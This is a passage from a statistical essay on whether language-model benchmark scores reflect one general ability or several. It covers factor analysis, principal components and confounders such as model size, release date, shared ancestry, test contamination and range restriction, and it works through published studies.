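| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.67 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 |

Principal component analysis replaces the three scores with weighted sums of them, called components. After rescaling, each score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most between models, among those whose squared weights add up to 1. Here its weights are 0.58, 0.54 and 0.61, and its variance is 2.38, or 79% of the total. A second component, uncorrelated with the first, accounts for 15%, and a third for the remaining 6%.

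Components summarise everything in the scores, including luck and the peculiarities of each test. Factor analysis tries to separate what the tests share from what they don't. If a single factor is responsible for the correlations, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so

loading of HellaSwag = √(0.58 × 0.82 / 0.67) = 0.84.

The same calculation gives 0.69 for GSM8K and 0.97 for US history. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. The shares for the three tests are 71%, 47% and 95%, which average 71%. So the same three correlations give a component that accounts for 79% of the variance and a factor that accounts for 71%. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) prefers factor analysis for questions of validity because components mix shared variance with variance unique to one test.

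Three tests can't show whether one factor is enough, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test makes it possible to check. WinoGrande, in which models fill a gap in a sentence, correlates 0.95 with HellaSwag, 0.69 with GSM8K and 0.89 with US history. If one factor were enough, dividing each correlation by the other test's loading would give the same loading for WinoGrande each time, but it gives 1.13, 1.00 and 0.91. A loading of 1.13 is impossible, since a factor can't account for more than all of a test's variance. HellaSwag and WinoGrande must share something that they don't share with the other two tests.

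A large first component is almost another way of saying that the average correlation is high. Suppose we simply add up a model's standardised scores, giving every test the same weight. With K tests and an average correlation of r, this sum accounts for

share of variance = r + (1 − r) / K.

The first component uses the weights that account for the most variance, so its share is at least as large. In the example, r is 0.69 and the formula gives 79%, almost the same as the first component's actual share.

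Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps every component that accounts for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis is often stricter. The researcher generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps only components larger than 95% of their random counterparts. The choice of rule can change the number of factors substantially. Zhu cites work by Maimon and colleagues, who found eight factors among 44 benchmarks using the Kaiser rule and a threshold for total variance.

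### Three factors in 29 models

Four studies of language models show how much the results vary: Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, Haznitrama and colleagues, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Reported result | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% | At least 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor 66%, plus a smaller factor | At least 75% |
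| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% | At least 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% | 90% |

The last column puts the studies on one scale, the share of variance that the first component accounts for. For the first two studies, the minimum follows from the formula above and average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. For Haznitrama and colleagues, the minimum is the share for a single factor, because a first component always accounts for at least as much variance. Krakauer compares his 90%, which is for a component, with Ilić and Gignac's 66%, which is for a factor, so part of the difference comes from the method.

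More than half of the variance in the language-model scores that Burnell and colleagues analysed lies along a single dimension, although they conclude that the models' capabilities are "not monolithic". They took the scores from HELM, a public collection of results, and used a rule that weighs fit against simplicity to settle on three factors. They named each factor after the tasks that loaded most strongly on it. Comprehension covers tasks such as summarising news articles, language modelling covers predicting the next words of a text, and reasoning covers mathematics problems and abstract patterns. MMLU loaded 0.64 on reasoning and 0.45 on comprehension.

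The statistical model fitted the data badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.26, and researchers usually want 0.08 or less. Its CFI, which measures improvement over a model with no correlations, was 0.70, and they usually want 0.95 or more. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with few cases. It produced the same three groups of tasks, except that it left out a law-school admission test. This makes it less likely that the groups are a product of one statistical method, but both analyses used the same 29 language models.

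A few of those models account for much of the result. Two closely related versions of InstructGPT contribute 78% of the variation in reasoning scores. They scored 3.58 and 3.11, while the next best model scored 1.04 and most scored below zero. The smallest InstructGPT scored −4.00 on language modelling and contributes 56% of the variation in those scores.

Still, some differences between models are hard to describe with a single ability. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, and this training evidently didn't raise or lower all scores together. The three smaller InstructGPT models scored between 1.1 and 3.5 points lower on language modelling than GPT-3 models of the same size, but about the same on reasoning. The two largest scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on language modelling and more than 3 points higher on reasoning.

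The three factors of Burnell and colleagues and the general factor of Ilić and Gignac conflict less than *ADELE technical blog* suggests when it cites them as conflicting results. Among the three factors, comprehension correlates 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and those two correlate 0.22 with each other. Applying the calculation for three tests to these factors gives loadings on a general factor of 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. With only 29 models, the correlations are too uncertain to show that the general factor is comprehension. But the data are compatible with either three separate factors or three factors with a general one above them.

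### The failed Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Ilić and Gignac assigned three tests to each of four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They then put a general factor above the four and tested whether this structure fitted the scores.

The analysis gave no interpretable solution. For two of the four abilities, the program estimated a negative value for the variance that the general factor left unexplained. This is impossible, because the general factor would have to account for more than 100% of the differences between models in those abilities.

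Some of the assignments of benchmarks to abilities were doubtful. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag as fluid reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge. HellaSwag correlates only 0.45 with an elementary mathematics test in Ilić and Gignac's fluid reasoning group, but 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they put under reading and writing. Momentè and colleagues used WinoGrande to measure common-sense reasoning in their nine-model study.

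Ilić and Gignac then looked for a structure that did fit. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model had a TLI of 0.814. TLI is a measure of fit similar to CFI, and they wanted it to be at least 0.95. A two-factor model raised it only to 0.870 and gave HellaSwag an impossible loading of 1.07. They settled on a general factor for all 12 tests, a smaller factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. One link connected HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Another connected two mathematics tests, and they added it because the program's output indicated that it would improve the fit.

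This model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089, which was slightly above the researchers' limit. They accepted it because another measure of misfit was very low. The good fit is weaker evidence than it would have been for the structure they originally planned, because they chose this one after seeing the data. They obtained similar results with 1,599 and 2,415 language models, but all three samples came from the same pool, so the larger ones don't provide an independent test.

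Ilić and Gignac couldn't recover the structure of human abilities from the available benchmarks, but this doesn't show that models lack the four abilities. Nine of the 12 tests consist of MMLU questions, so they share a format and a source. Two of the three fluid-reasoning tests are mathematical, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of the three is a good measure of fluid reasoning.

The narrow range of tests may also help explain why the general factor is stronger in models than in people, where it usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. None of the tests measures spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. The 12 tests were also more reliable, with a median reliability of 0.97, compared with the 0.75 to 0.80 that Ilić and Gignac consider realistic for parts of a standard intelligence test. Correcting for unreliability removes a little under half of the gap in average correlation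 between models and people, raising the average from about 0.48 to about 0.61 in people and from 0.73 to 0.75 in models.

In Ilić and Gignac's study, the average loading on the general factor was 0.81. Two tests with that loading and nothing else in common would correlate at 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.66. If scores are normally distributed, that is a Kendall's tau of about 0.46. In the nine-model study, working memory has a tau of 0.44 with both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and mostly different tests, but it suggests that a general factor alone could produce correlations of that size. With only nine models, even the tau of 0.61 between working memory and Taboo isn't far enough above 0.46 to be convincing evidence of a more specific link.

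### Signs of a second dimension

Later studies also find one dominant dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed scores from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that runs the same benchmarks on many models. Parallel analysis supported a single factor. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor, so it accounts for at least 58% of the variance in each of them. Zhu analysed a later snapshot of the same leaderboard, from July 2026, with complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis again supported one factor.

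But Zhu also tested whether one factor was enough for prediction, by leaving out each benchmark in turn and predicting the models' scores on it from the other 11, using either one factor or three. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. Three factors also helped with the other eight benchmarks. The gain is small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Still, it shows that benchmark scores can contain useful information beyond the general factor even when parallel analysis finds no second one. In the response data of *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, parallel analysis supported up to three factors.

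Krakauer asks whether the general dimension is weakening. His main analysis covers 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (short programming tasks), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). To follow changes over time, he divides models into four periods and leaves out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
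| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer sees signs that a second dimension emerged then, separating models good at long searches for an answer from models good at recall.

With so few models, the percentages are weak evidence about structure. If the four benchmarks were unrelated and scores were normally distributed, the first component would still average about 72% for three models and somewhere between 50% and 67% for four. The 64% in the last period could therefore reflect two dimensions or just noise. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on somewhat larger groups of models, and he attributes it to developers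 adopting more varied designs. However, average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between those periods. As models approach full marks, their scores have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations by itself.

Parallel analysis can't settle the question either. It retained only one component in all of Krakauer's analyses, but in the main analysis it could not have retained a second. The first component accounted for 4.5 of the total variance of 5, leaving at most 0.5 for the second, which needed more than 1.48 to be retained.

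Other data also suggest a second dimension, though not the same one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one dominant dimension in a large collection of benchmark results, and a second called "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes models that score high on Claudiness as strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Krakauer's second component instead contrasts coding and school arithmetic with competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Ilić and Gignac's smaller factor covers knowledge and reading.

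The first dimension isn't entirely fixed either. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, all the weights are between 0.44 and 0.46. When he adds MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only nine models have complete scores, and the weight of HumanEval falls to 0.20. The meaning of "general" performance therefore depends partly on which tests and models are included. None of these collections includes a proper set of tests for working memory, theory of mind or the other abilities in the nine-model study, so we can't tell from their factors whether those abilities are distinct in models.

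### Trade-offs after removing the first component

Krakauer also looks for specialisation by subtracting the first, general component from the scores and correlating what is left. Seven of the ten resulting correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. He concludes that, once the general component is removed, "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another".

The average would have been about −0.24 even without any trade-offs. Because the five weights are nearly equal, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting a model's average standardised score from each of its scores. For example, a model with standardised scores of 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 has an average of 1.0, so its leftovers are 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. Two of the leftovers are negative even though all five scores are above average, because the five leftovers have to add up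 to zero.

This fixes the average correlation between leftovers. Suppose there are K tests, the leftovers on each have variance v, and the average covariance between two tests is c. The leftovers of every model add up to zero, so their sum has no variance:

K × v + K × (K − 1) × c = 0.

The average correlation is therefore

c / v = −1 / (K − 1).

When we subtract a component calculated from the test scores, the correlation between the leftovers is −1 with two tests and −0.25 with five. The result is only approximate when weights and variances differ slightly, which explains the small gap between −0.25 and Krakauer's −0.24. The correlation is negative because the component contains part of what is peculiar to each test. Krakauer expected correlations near zero, which would be right if we could observe the general factor itself and subtract it.

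Only differences between pairs of benchmarks can be informative. If the benchmarks shared only a general factor, each leftover correlation should be around −0.25. With 19 models, it would usually fall between about −0.63 and 0.23 by chance. Several of Krakauer's values fall outside that range. The leftover correlation is 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, −0.80 between GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, and −0.68 between GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. These are probably not all due to chance.

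Krakauer calls the two pairs "reasoning" and "execution", but they also differ in difficulty. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier, so strong models all score near full marks on them but still differ on MATH and GPQA Diamond. That alone could make the two harder benchmarks group together. Before the subtraction, all ten correlations are positive, so models that are better at graduate-level science also tend to be better at school arithmetic. Even a real grouping would therefore not be a trade-off. The negative correlations that remain after the subtraction mean that some models are further ahead in one than in the other.

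Comparisons between periods add little. The leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the second and third periods, which Krakauer interprets as the reasoning group breaking up. But each period had only seven models, and a large change could have appeared in any of ten pairs. In the four-benchmark analysis, he treats four pairs as genuine trade-offs because their correlations were negative in both periods. But with four benchmarks the expected average correlation is −0.33, so most pairs should be negative both times.

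### One cause, shared skills or mutual reinforcement

Krakauer distinguishes between "psychometric g", the statistical pattern in people's scores, and "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. Psychologists agree that the pattern exists but disagree about whether the capacity does. They have proposed at least three kinds of explanation for the pattern, and a small example shows why correlations can't be used to distinguish between them. Suppose three tests correlate at 0.5 with one another. The calculation used earlier gives each a loading of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5), or 0.71, on a general factor that accounts for half the variance.

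One explanation is that all the scores share a common cause. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy that differs between people, and Arthur Jensen later suggested it was the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. If each score is 0.71 times such a capacity plus an unrelated remainder, every pair of tests correlates at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

Overlapping skills can produce the same correlations. Godfrey Thomson made this argument against Spearman in 1916, and Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived it a century later in their process overlap theory. Suppose that word problems require reading and calculation, physics questions require calculation and recall, and history questions require recall and reading. Suppose also that the three skills are unrelated and contribute equally to the scores. Any two tests share one skill, so their scores correlate at 0.5. Factor analysis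 then finds a general factor, even though there is no skill that all three tests require.

Abilities may also reinforce one another as they develop, as Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. Someone who reads better learns more facts, and knowing more facts makes reading easier. In a simplified version, three abilities start out unrelated, and each ends up at its starting level plus one-fifth of the sum of the other two's final levels. The final levels again correlate at exactly 0.5. The abilities remain distinct in this model, and they correlate because they affect one another, without any general ability.

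All three explanations are plausible for language models. The common cause could be model size or the amount of training. Skills could overlap because nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand written instructions and answer in a particular form. Skills could also reinforce each other during training, if learning to program helped a model learn mathematics and vice versa.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that general performance can emerge from overlapping task demands and from shared inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make some patterns easier to learn than others. Since these could explain the correlations, they see no need to assume that models have a single property called intelligence. That is a good reason not to infer intelligence from a positive manifold, but it isn't evidence that overlap explains the correlations.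 They don't identify which demands overlap or show that the overlap is large enough. Ilić and Gignac are also cautious, calling their factor "artificial general ability" and leaving open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training.

More data of the same kind won't necessarily help researchers tell whether there is a general factor behind the scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. One has a general factor above six benchmark factors, another has a general factor alongside them, and a third has six correlated factors and no general factor. All three fit equally well by one standard measure, with an RMSEA of 0.05.

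Hardy and colleagues also tested how well each structure predicted answers they had held back, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two structures with a general factor scored 0.94 and 0.95, and the one with correlated factors scored 0.73. But a structure with six unrelated factors also scored 0.95, although it had the worst fit, with an RMSEA of 0.09. Hardy and colleagues prefer the structure with a general factor alongside benchmark factors, which fit well and predicted most accurately. This is a sensible choice for describing scores, but overlapping skills or mutual reinforcement could produce the same structure.

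Each explanation implies something different about which abilities a benchmark requires. If the scores have a common cause, a working-memory test and a benchmark can correlate even though neither requires the ability that the other measures. If the two require overlapping skills, the shared skill may be following instructions rather than working memory. If abilities reinforce each other, working memory may have helped a model acquire the skills that the benchmark tests, even if the model doesn't use working memory when answering.

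Training a model only to calculate better could help to separate these possibilities. If a common cause alone explains the correlations, scores on tests that don't involve calculation should not improve. Those scores should also stay the same if the correlations come from overlapping skills, but any test that requires calculation should improve immediately. If skills reinforce each other, better calculation should also make it easier for the model to learn other skills in later training.

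## How the choice of models shapes the correlation

Larger language models tend to do better on almost every test, so size could make working-memory scores and MMLU scores rise together even if no MMLU question requires working memory. The fifth premise is that neither a confounder such as size nor the choice of models produced the correlation.

### Holding model size fixed

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would be related if a third property, here model size, did not vary. For Kendall's tau the formula is

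partial tau = (τ_AB − τ_AS × τ_BS) / √((1 − τ_AS²) × (1 − τ_BS²)),

where A and B are the two tests and S is size. The product τ_AS × τ_BS is roughly the correlation that size would produce by itself. Subtracting it leaves the part that size doesn't explain, and the square root allows for the fact that scores vary less once size is fixed.

In the nine-model study, size has a tau of 0.56 with working memory, 0.72 with the game Taboo and 0.67 with MMLU. For working memory and Taboo, the calculation is

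(0.61 − 0.56 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.56²) × (1 − 0.72²)) = 0.36.

The table gives the results for four of the abilities.

| Correlation | Tau | Tau with size held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory and Taboo | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Working memory and MMLU | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Theory of mind and Taboo | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Theory of mind and MMLU | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Planning and Taboo | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Planning and MMLU | 0.78 | 0.72 |
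| Logical reasoning and Taboo | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Logical reasoning and MMLU | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Momentè and colleagues didn't report partial correlations, so these are new calculations from their published scores. The table treats Qwen2.5-7B as slightly larger than OLMo-2-7B, although the study lists both at 7 billion parameters. Treating them as equal changes the partial correlations for working memory to 0.39 with Taboo and 0.15 with MMLU.

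Model size explains little of the link between MMLU and either planning or logical reasoning, but much more of the links with working memory. The rankings also show this without the formula. Three of the nine models have more than 30 billion parameters, and they take the top three places on working memory, Taboo and MMLU. Half of the 36 possible pairs compare one of these three with one of the six smaller models, and all three tests rank the larger model higher in those 18 pairs. In the other 18, the order on working memory matches the order on Taboo in 11 pairs and the order on MMLU in only 8.

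The product in the formula only roughly estimates the correlation that size alone would produce. If sizes and scores follow a normal distribution, size alone would give a tau of about 0.49 between working memory and Taboo, compared with the actual 0.61, and about 0.46 between working memory and MMLU, compared with the actual 0.44. Size alone could therefore explain the correlation with MMLU, and the excess of 0.12 for Taboo could easily be due to chance.

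But nine models are too few to settle the question. The correlations again depend heavily on Falcon3-10B and Phi-4-mini, the two models with doubtful working-memory scores. Without them, working memory has a partial correlation of 0.20 with Taboo and 0.58 with MMLU.

### When size works through the ability

Holding size fixed is appropriate if size affects the two scores separately. For example, larger models might have better working memory and also know more, while MMLU tests only knowledge. But if larger models do better on MMLU because they have better working memory, holding size fixed would remove much of the evidence that MMLU scores depend on working memory.

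Suppose that a benchmark depends on a single ability, with a loading of 0.8, and that a test of the same ability has a loading of 0.7. The test and the benchmark then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Suppose also that model size correlates 0.95 with the ability and affects the scores only through it. Size then correlates 0.67 with the test and 0.76 with the benchmark, and the partial correlation between test and benchmark, controlling for size, is 0.11. Little of the correlation remains, even though the test and the benchmark measure the same ability, because models of the same size differ little in that ability.

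The same three correlations could also arise if model size raised each score separately and the benchmark had little to do with the ability. The correlation between working memory and MMLU may therefore have fallen from 0.44 to 0.12 because MMLU does not depend on working memory, or because it depends on a working memory that grows with size and that the n-back test measures badly.

Kearns uses a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. On a large set of leaderboard results, this statistical model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and removed a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for size. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than methods that ignore measurement error, which is a good reason to use it for prediction. But it assumes that size affects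 scores through capabilities, so a good fit doesn't show which capability a benchmark requires.

Models whose ability does not closely follow their size would provide more informative data, such as several models of the same size that differ in working memory because their developers trained them differently. The nine-model study has few such cases. The large models closest in size are Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and Llama scores higher on working memory but lower on both Taboo and MMLU.

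### Size and release date in larger studies

Across 29 models, Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of model size correlated 0.70 with their comprehension factor, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. The intervals were wide, and the one for reasoning ran from 0.19 to 0.73. Controlling for size by applying the partial-correlation formula to these figures reduces the correlation between comprehension and reasoning from 0.51 to 0.25, between comprehension and language modelling from 0.43 to 0.14, and between reasoning and language modelling from 0.22 to −0.04. Size could therefore account for much of the correlation among the three factors.

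A confounder can also hide a correlation. In the same data, instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) correlated 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling. By itself, this would give the two factors a correlation of about −0.22. Mixing tuned and untuned models can therefore make two abilities look less related than they are within either group.

Size explains less in the larger sample that Ilić and Gignac used. Among 577 models, the number of parameters had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 and a rank correlation of 0.62 with the general factor. If size affected scores only through the general factor, two tests with the average loading of 0.81 would each correlate with size at 0.81 × 0.54, or 0.44. Size would then contribute about 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19, to the correlation between the two tests, compared with an average correlation of 0.73 in this sample.

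An ordinary correlation with the raw parameter count probably understates the effect of scale, because it measures a straight-line relationship and general-factor scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and slowly after 30 billion. Burnell and colleagues used the logarithm of size instead, as did Hou and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.80. The parameter count also doesn't reflect how much text a model was trained on, a figure Ilić and Gignac couldn't obtain for enough models to analyse.

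Release date is a broader confounder, because newer models tend to have better training data and methods as well as more computing power. For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a straight line predicting the scores of 19 models from their release dates, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Date accounted for between 47% of the variance in scores (GSM8K, school arithmetic) and 72% (GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science). If date were the only thing these two benchmarks had in common, their scores would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

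After Krakauer removed the trend, all ten correlations were still positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The average correlation was 0.71, which he compares with 0.82 before the correction, but elsewhere he gives 0.82 as the average for a different set of eight benchmarks. With nearly equal weights, a first component that accounts for 90% of the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.88 for these five benchmarks.

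So progress over time explains part of the general dimension but not most of it. However, the correction uses a straight line, which poorly describes scores that level off near 100%. It also leaves differences in size, because developers release large and small models on the same day. And if newer models score higher on science questions because they reason better, subtracting the trend discards some of the evidence for that.

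### Models with common ancestors

Developers often make a new language model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further, or by merging the parameters of several. They may also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Even models from rival companies learn from much of the same internet text. Krakauer points out that models are therefore not independent draws from a population, which is what a psychologist would like the people in a study to be.

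Including closely related models makes a correlation look more certain than it is. Adding a near-copy of each of the nine models to the score matrix would leave the tau between working memory and MMLU close to 0.44 but lower its p-value from 0.119 to about 0.01, even though the copies contain no new information.

Model families can also create a correlation. Imagine ten models descended from one ancestor and ten from another. The first family averages 60% on both a memory test and a law benchmark, and the second averages 40% on both. Within each family, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 25. The difference between the families adds a variance of 100 to each score, so the correlation across all 20 models is 100/125, or 0.80, entirely because of the difference between the two families. If the law averages had happened to be reversed, the correlation would have been −0.80.

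All the studies have this problem in some form. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 made 21 of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed. Only three of the five families in the nine-model study have more than one member. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with very few independent groups of models to treat their results as descriptions of only the models they tested.

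Ilić and Gignac made the most thorough attempt to remove relatives. They began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, which they reduced in several steps:

- A clustering program removed groups of nearly redundant models, leaving 2,680. The researchers set its sensitivity by trying it on groups of models that they knew to be slight variations of one another.
- Another 264 models had disappeared from the site three months later, and one was a duplicate whose name differed only in a capital letter. This left 2,415.
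- The researchers then compared names. If two models had the same number of parameters, and 20 or fewer single-character changes would turn one name into the other, they counted as too similar. This left 591.

They also made a sample of 1,599 models by judging names and sizes themselves. All three samples gave similar results, and they offer this as evidence that related models had not inflated the correlations.

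Names do not reliably identify models with shared ancestry. Two descendants of the same model both stay in the sample if their names differ enough. Even unrelated models count as duplicates if they are the same size and their names have at most 20 characters, because turning one name into another never takes more changes than the longer name has characters. The median model in the final sample has 7.24 billion parameters. Mistral 7B, a popular starting point for fine-tuning, is the same size, so many of the 591 models may still be its descendants. If all three samples contain descendants of the same few models, their agreement is weak evidence about the effect of ancestry.

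Ilić and Gignac reply that training time, data, and many other choices affect performance, so models with the same architecture can still be distinct. This is true, but distinct models can still be statistically dependent. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used family records for up to 2,934 public models to predict their answers to benchmark questions. Their method pulls the estimates for parent models and their descendants towards each other. On some tasks, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with methods that ignore ancestry. A model's relatives therefore help predict its scores, which wouldn't happen if the rows of the score matrix were independent.

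### Family trees from model outputs

Developers don't always disclose a model's ancestry, but researchers can estimate it from what the model writes. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from genetics. They cut off mathematical or programming texts after a few words, had each model continue them many times, and recorded the first four characters of every continuation. The cut-off text plays the part of a gene, and the four characters are the variant that the model carries. The similarity of two models is

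similarity = Σ p₁p₂ / √(Σ p₁² × Σ p₂²),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each continuation in the two models' outputs, and the sums run over all continuations of all the texts. Suppose that there is one text with two possible continuations. If model 1 chooses them 80% and 20% of the time and model 2 chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, their similarity is 0.56/√(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94. A third model that always chose the continuation that model 1 rarely chooses would have a similarity of only 0.24 with model 1.

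Yax and colleagues found that 128 texts with 32 continuations each gave a good balance between precision and computation. They applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and the resulting trees largely matched the known families. The distances also helped to predict benchmark scores. They tested this by leaving out a whole family at a time, because scores within a family can be so highly correlated that leaving out single models would make prediction look too easy. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes another tree based on behaviour, which generally ordered models from older to newer without using release dates.

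*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models with more similar outputs are more likely to get the same questions wrong. On 30 models, its similarity measure added information to that of *PhyloLM*, and the two measures ranked pairs of models differently. A correction for ancestry could therefore depend on which measure the researcher chooses.

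Linguists have a similar problem when they compare languages, because related languages such as Spanish and Italian are not independent cases. One remedy is to give each language family its own average, but as *Computational Typology* (2025) explains, this ignores the structure within families. Linguists increasingly use statistical models that include the whole family tree, so that closely related languages count for less than distantly related ones. No published study appears to have used this method for correlations between language-model benchmarks.

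Correcting for shared ancestry among the models would be worth trying, but it wouldn't remove every confounder. The simplest way is to compare only models from the same family. In the nine-model study, this leaves five pairs: three among the Qwen2.5 models, one among the Llama models and one among the OLMo-2 models. Working-memory scores order the models the same way as both Taboo and MMLU scores in four of the five pairs. However, models in a family differ mainly in size, so these comparisons control for ancestry but not for size. A correction based on similarity between models' outputs could also remove some of the ability under study. For example, two good models may continue a mathematical text in the same way because both continuations are correct.

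### Leaked questions and training for the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the questions of a test used to evaluate it. The model can score well by remembering the answers. When the training data contain two tests, contamination makes their scores rise together.

Suppose that scores on two tests are uncorrelated across models and have a variance of 25 on each test. Half of the models have then seen the questions from both tests, which raises their scores by 10 points on each. The leak adds 25 to the variance of each test, all of it shared, so the tests now correlate at 25/50, or 0.50. If those models had seen the questions from only one test, the leak would add variance unrelated to the other test and so weaken any real correlation between the two.

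Developers can produce the same effect without leaking any questions, by training a model on many similar exercises, such as multiple-choice questions or short logic puzzles. This is legitimate, and the model may really improve at them. But if some developers do more of this training than others, multiple-choice tests of different abilities will correlate because of it. Krakauer notes that companies optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, which has no close counterpart in ordinary psychological testing.

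Momentè and colleagues consider games less susceptible to contamination because training data can include only a small part of all possible conversations. Most of their ability tests, however, are public collections of fixed questions, as MMLU is. Logical reasoning may correlate better with MMLU than with Taboo partly because developers' training data and exercises resemble the questions in both MMLU and the reasoning test. The study can't rule this out because it didn't measure how much similar material each model was trained on.

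Researchers could check for contamination by using new or unpublished questions. If working memory correlated with MMLU but not with new questions on the same subjects, contamination would be a likely explanation. New questions don't correct for training on similar exercises, but researchers could address that by giving every model the same extra practice before testing and seeing whether the correlation remains.

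### Range restriction

A correlation depends on how much the models differ. Suppose benchmark scores have a variance of 100 across a wide range of models, of which 64 comes from differences in working memory and 36 from everything else. If a test measures working memory perfectly, its correlation with the benchmark is √(64/100), or 0.80. Now suppose a researcher includes only models with fairly similar working memory, which halves the standard deviation of that ability. Its contribution to the variance falls to a quarter, or 16, while the rest stays at 36. The correlation is now √(16/52), or 0.55. With a quarter of the original standard deviation, it would be √(4/40), or 0.32.

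The benchmark requires working memory equally in all three cases. Psychologists call this effect range restriction. Because of it, a weak correlation among similar models isn't good evidence that an ability doesn't matter, and two studies can report very different correlations for the same tests without either being wrong.

In the nine-model study, leaving out the three models with more than 30 billion parameters lowers the tau between working memory and Taboo from 0.61 to 0.33, and the tau between working memory and MMLU from 0.44 to −0.20. The fall could come from range restriction, since the remaining models have between 3.8 and 13 billion parameters and differ less in ability, or from removing model size as a confounder. Choosing models of similar size has both effects, and the correlations don't show how much each contributes. Range restriction alone wouldn't be expected to turn a positive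 correlation negative, but with six models a tau of −0.20 could easily arise by chance.

Choosing models by their results can even create a negative correlation. Suppose that two unrelated abilities each have scores of 1, 2 or 3, and that all nine combinations are equally common. If a leaderboard includes only models with a total of at least 4, six combinations remain, and the two abilities correlate at −0.5. Models that are weak in one ability qualify only if they are strong in the other. A study of the top models on a leaderboard could therefore find trade-offs that don't exist among models in general.

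Momentè and colleagues also selected models by score. They required at least 70% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and their nine models scored between 73% and 91%. This cutoff limits how much differences in instruction following can inflate the correlations. But the results apply to models that already follow instructions fairly well, and a wider range of models could produce a different pattern.

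### Benchmarks close to full marks

Range restriction also occurs when a benchmark becomes too easy and is saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum and hardly differ from one another. Krakauer marks scores above 90% as the range where a benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish between models.

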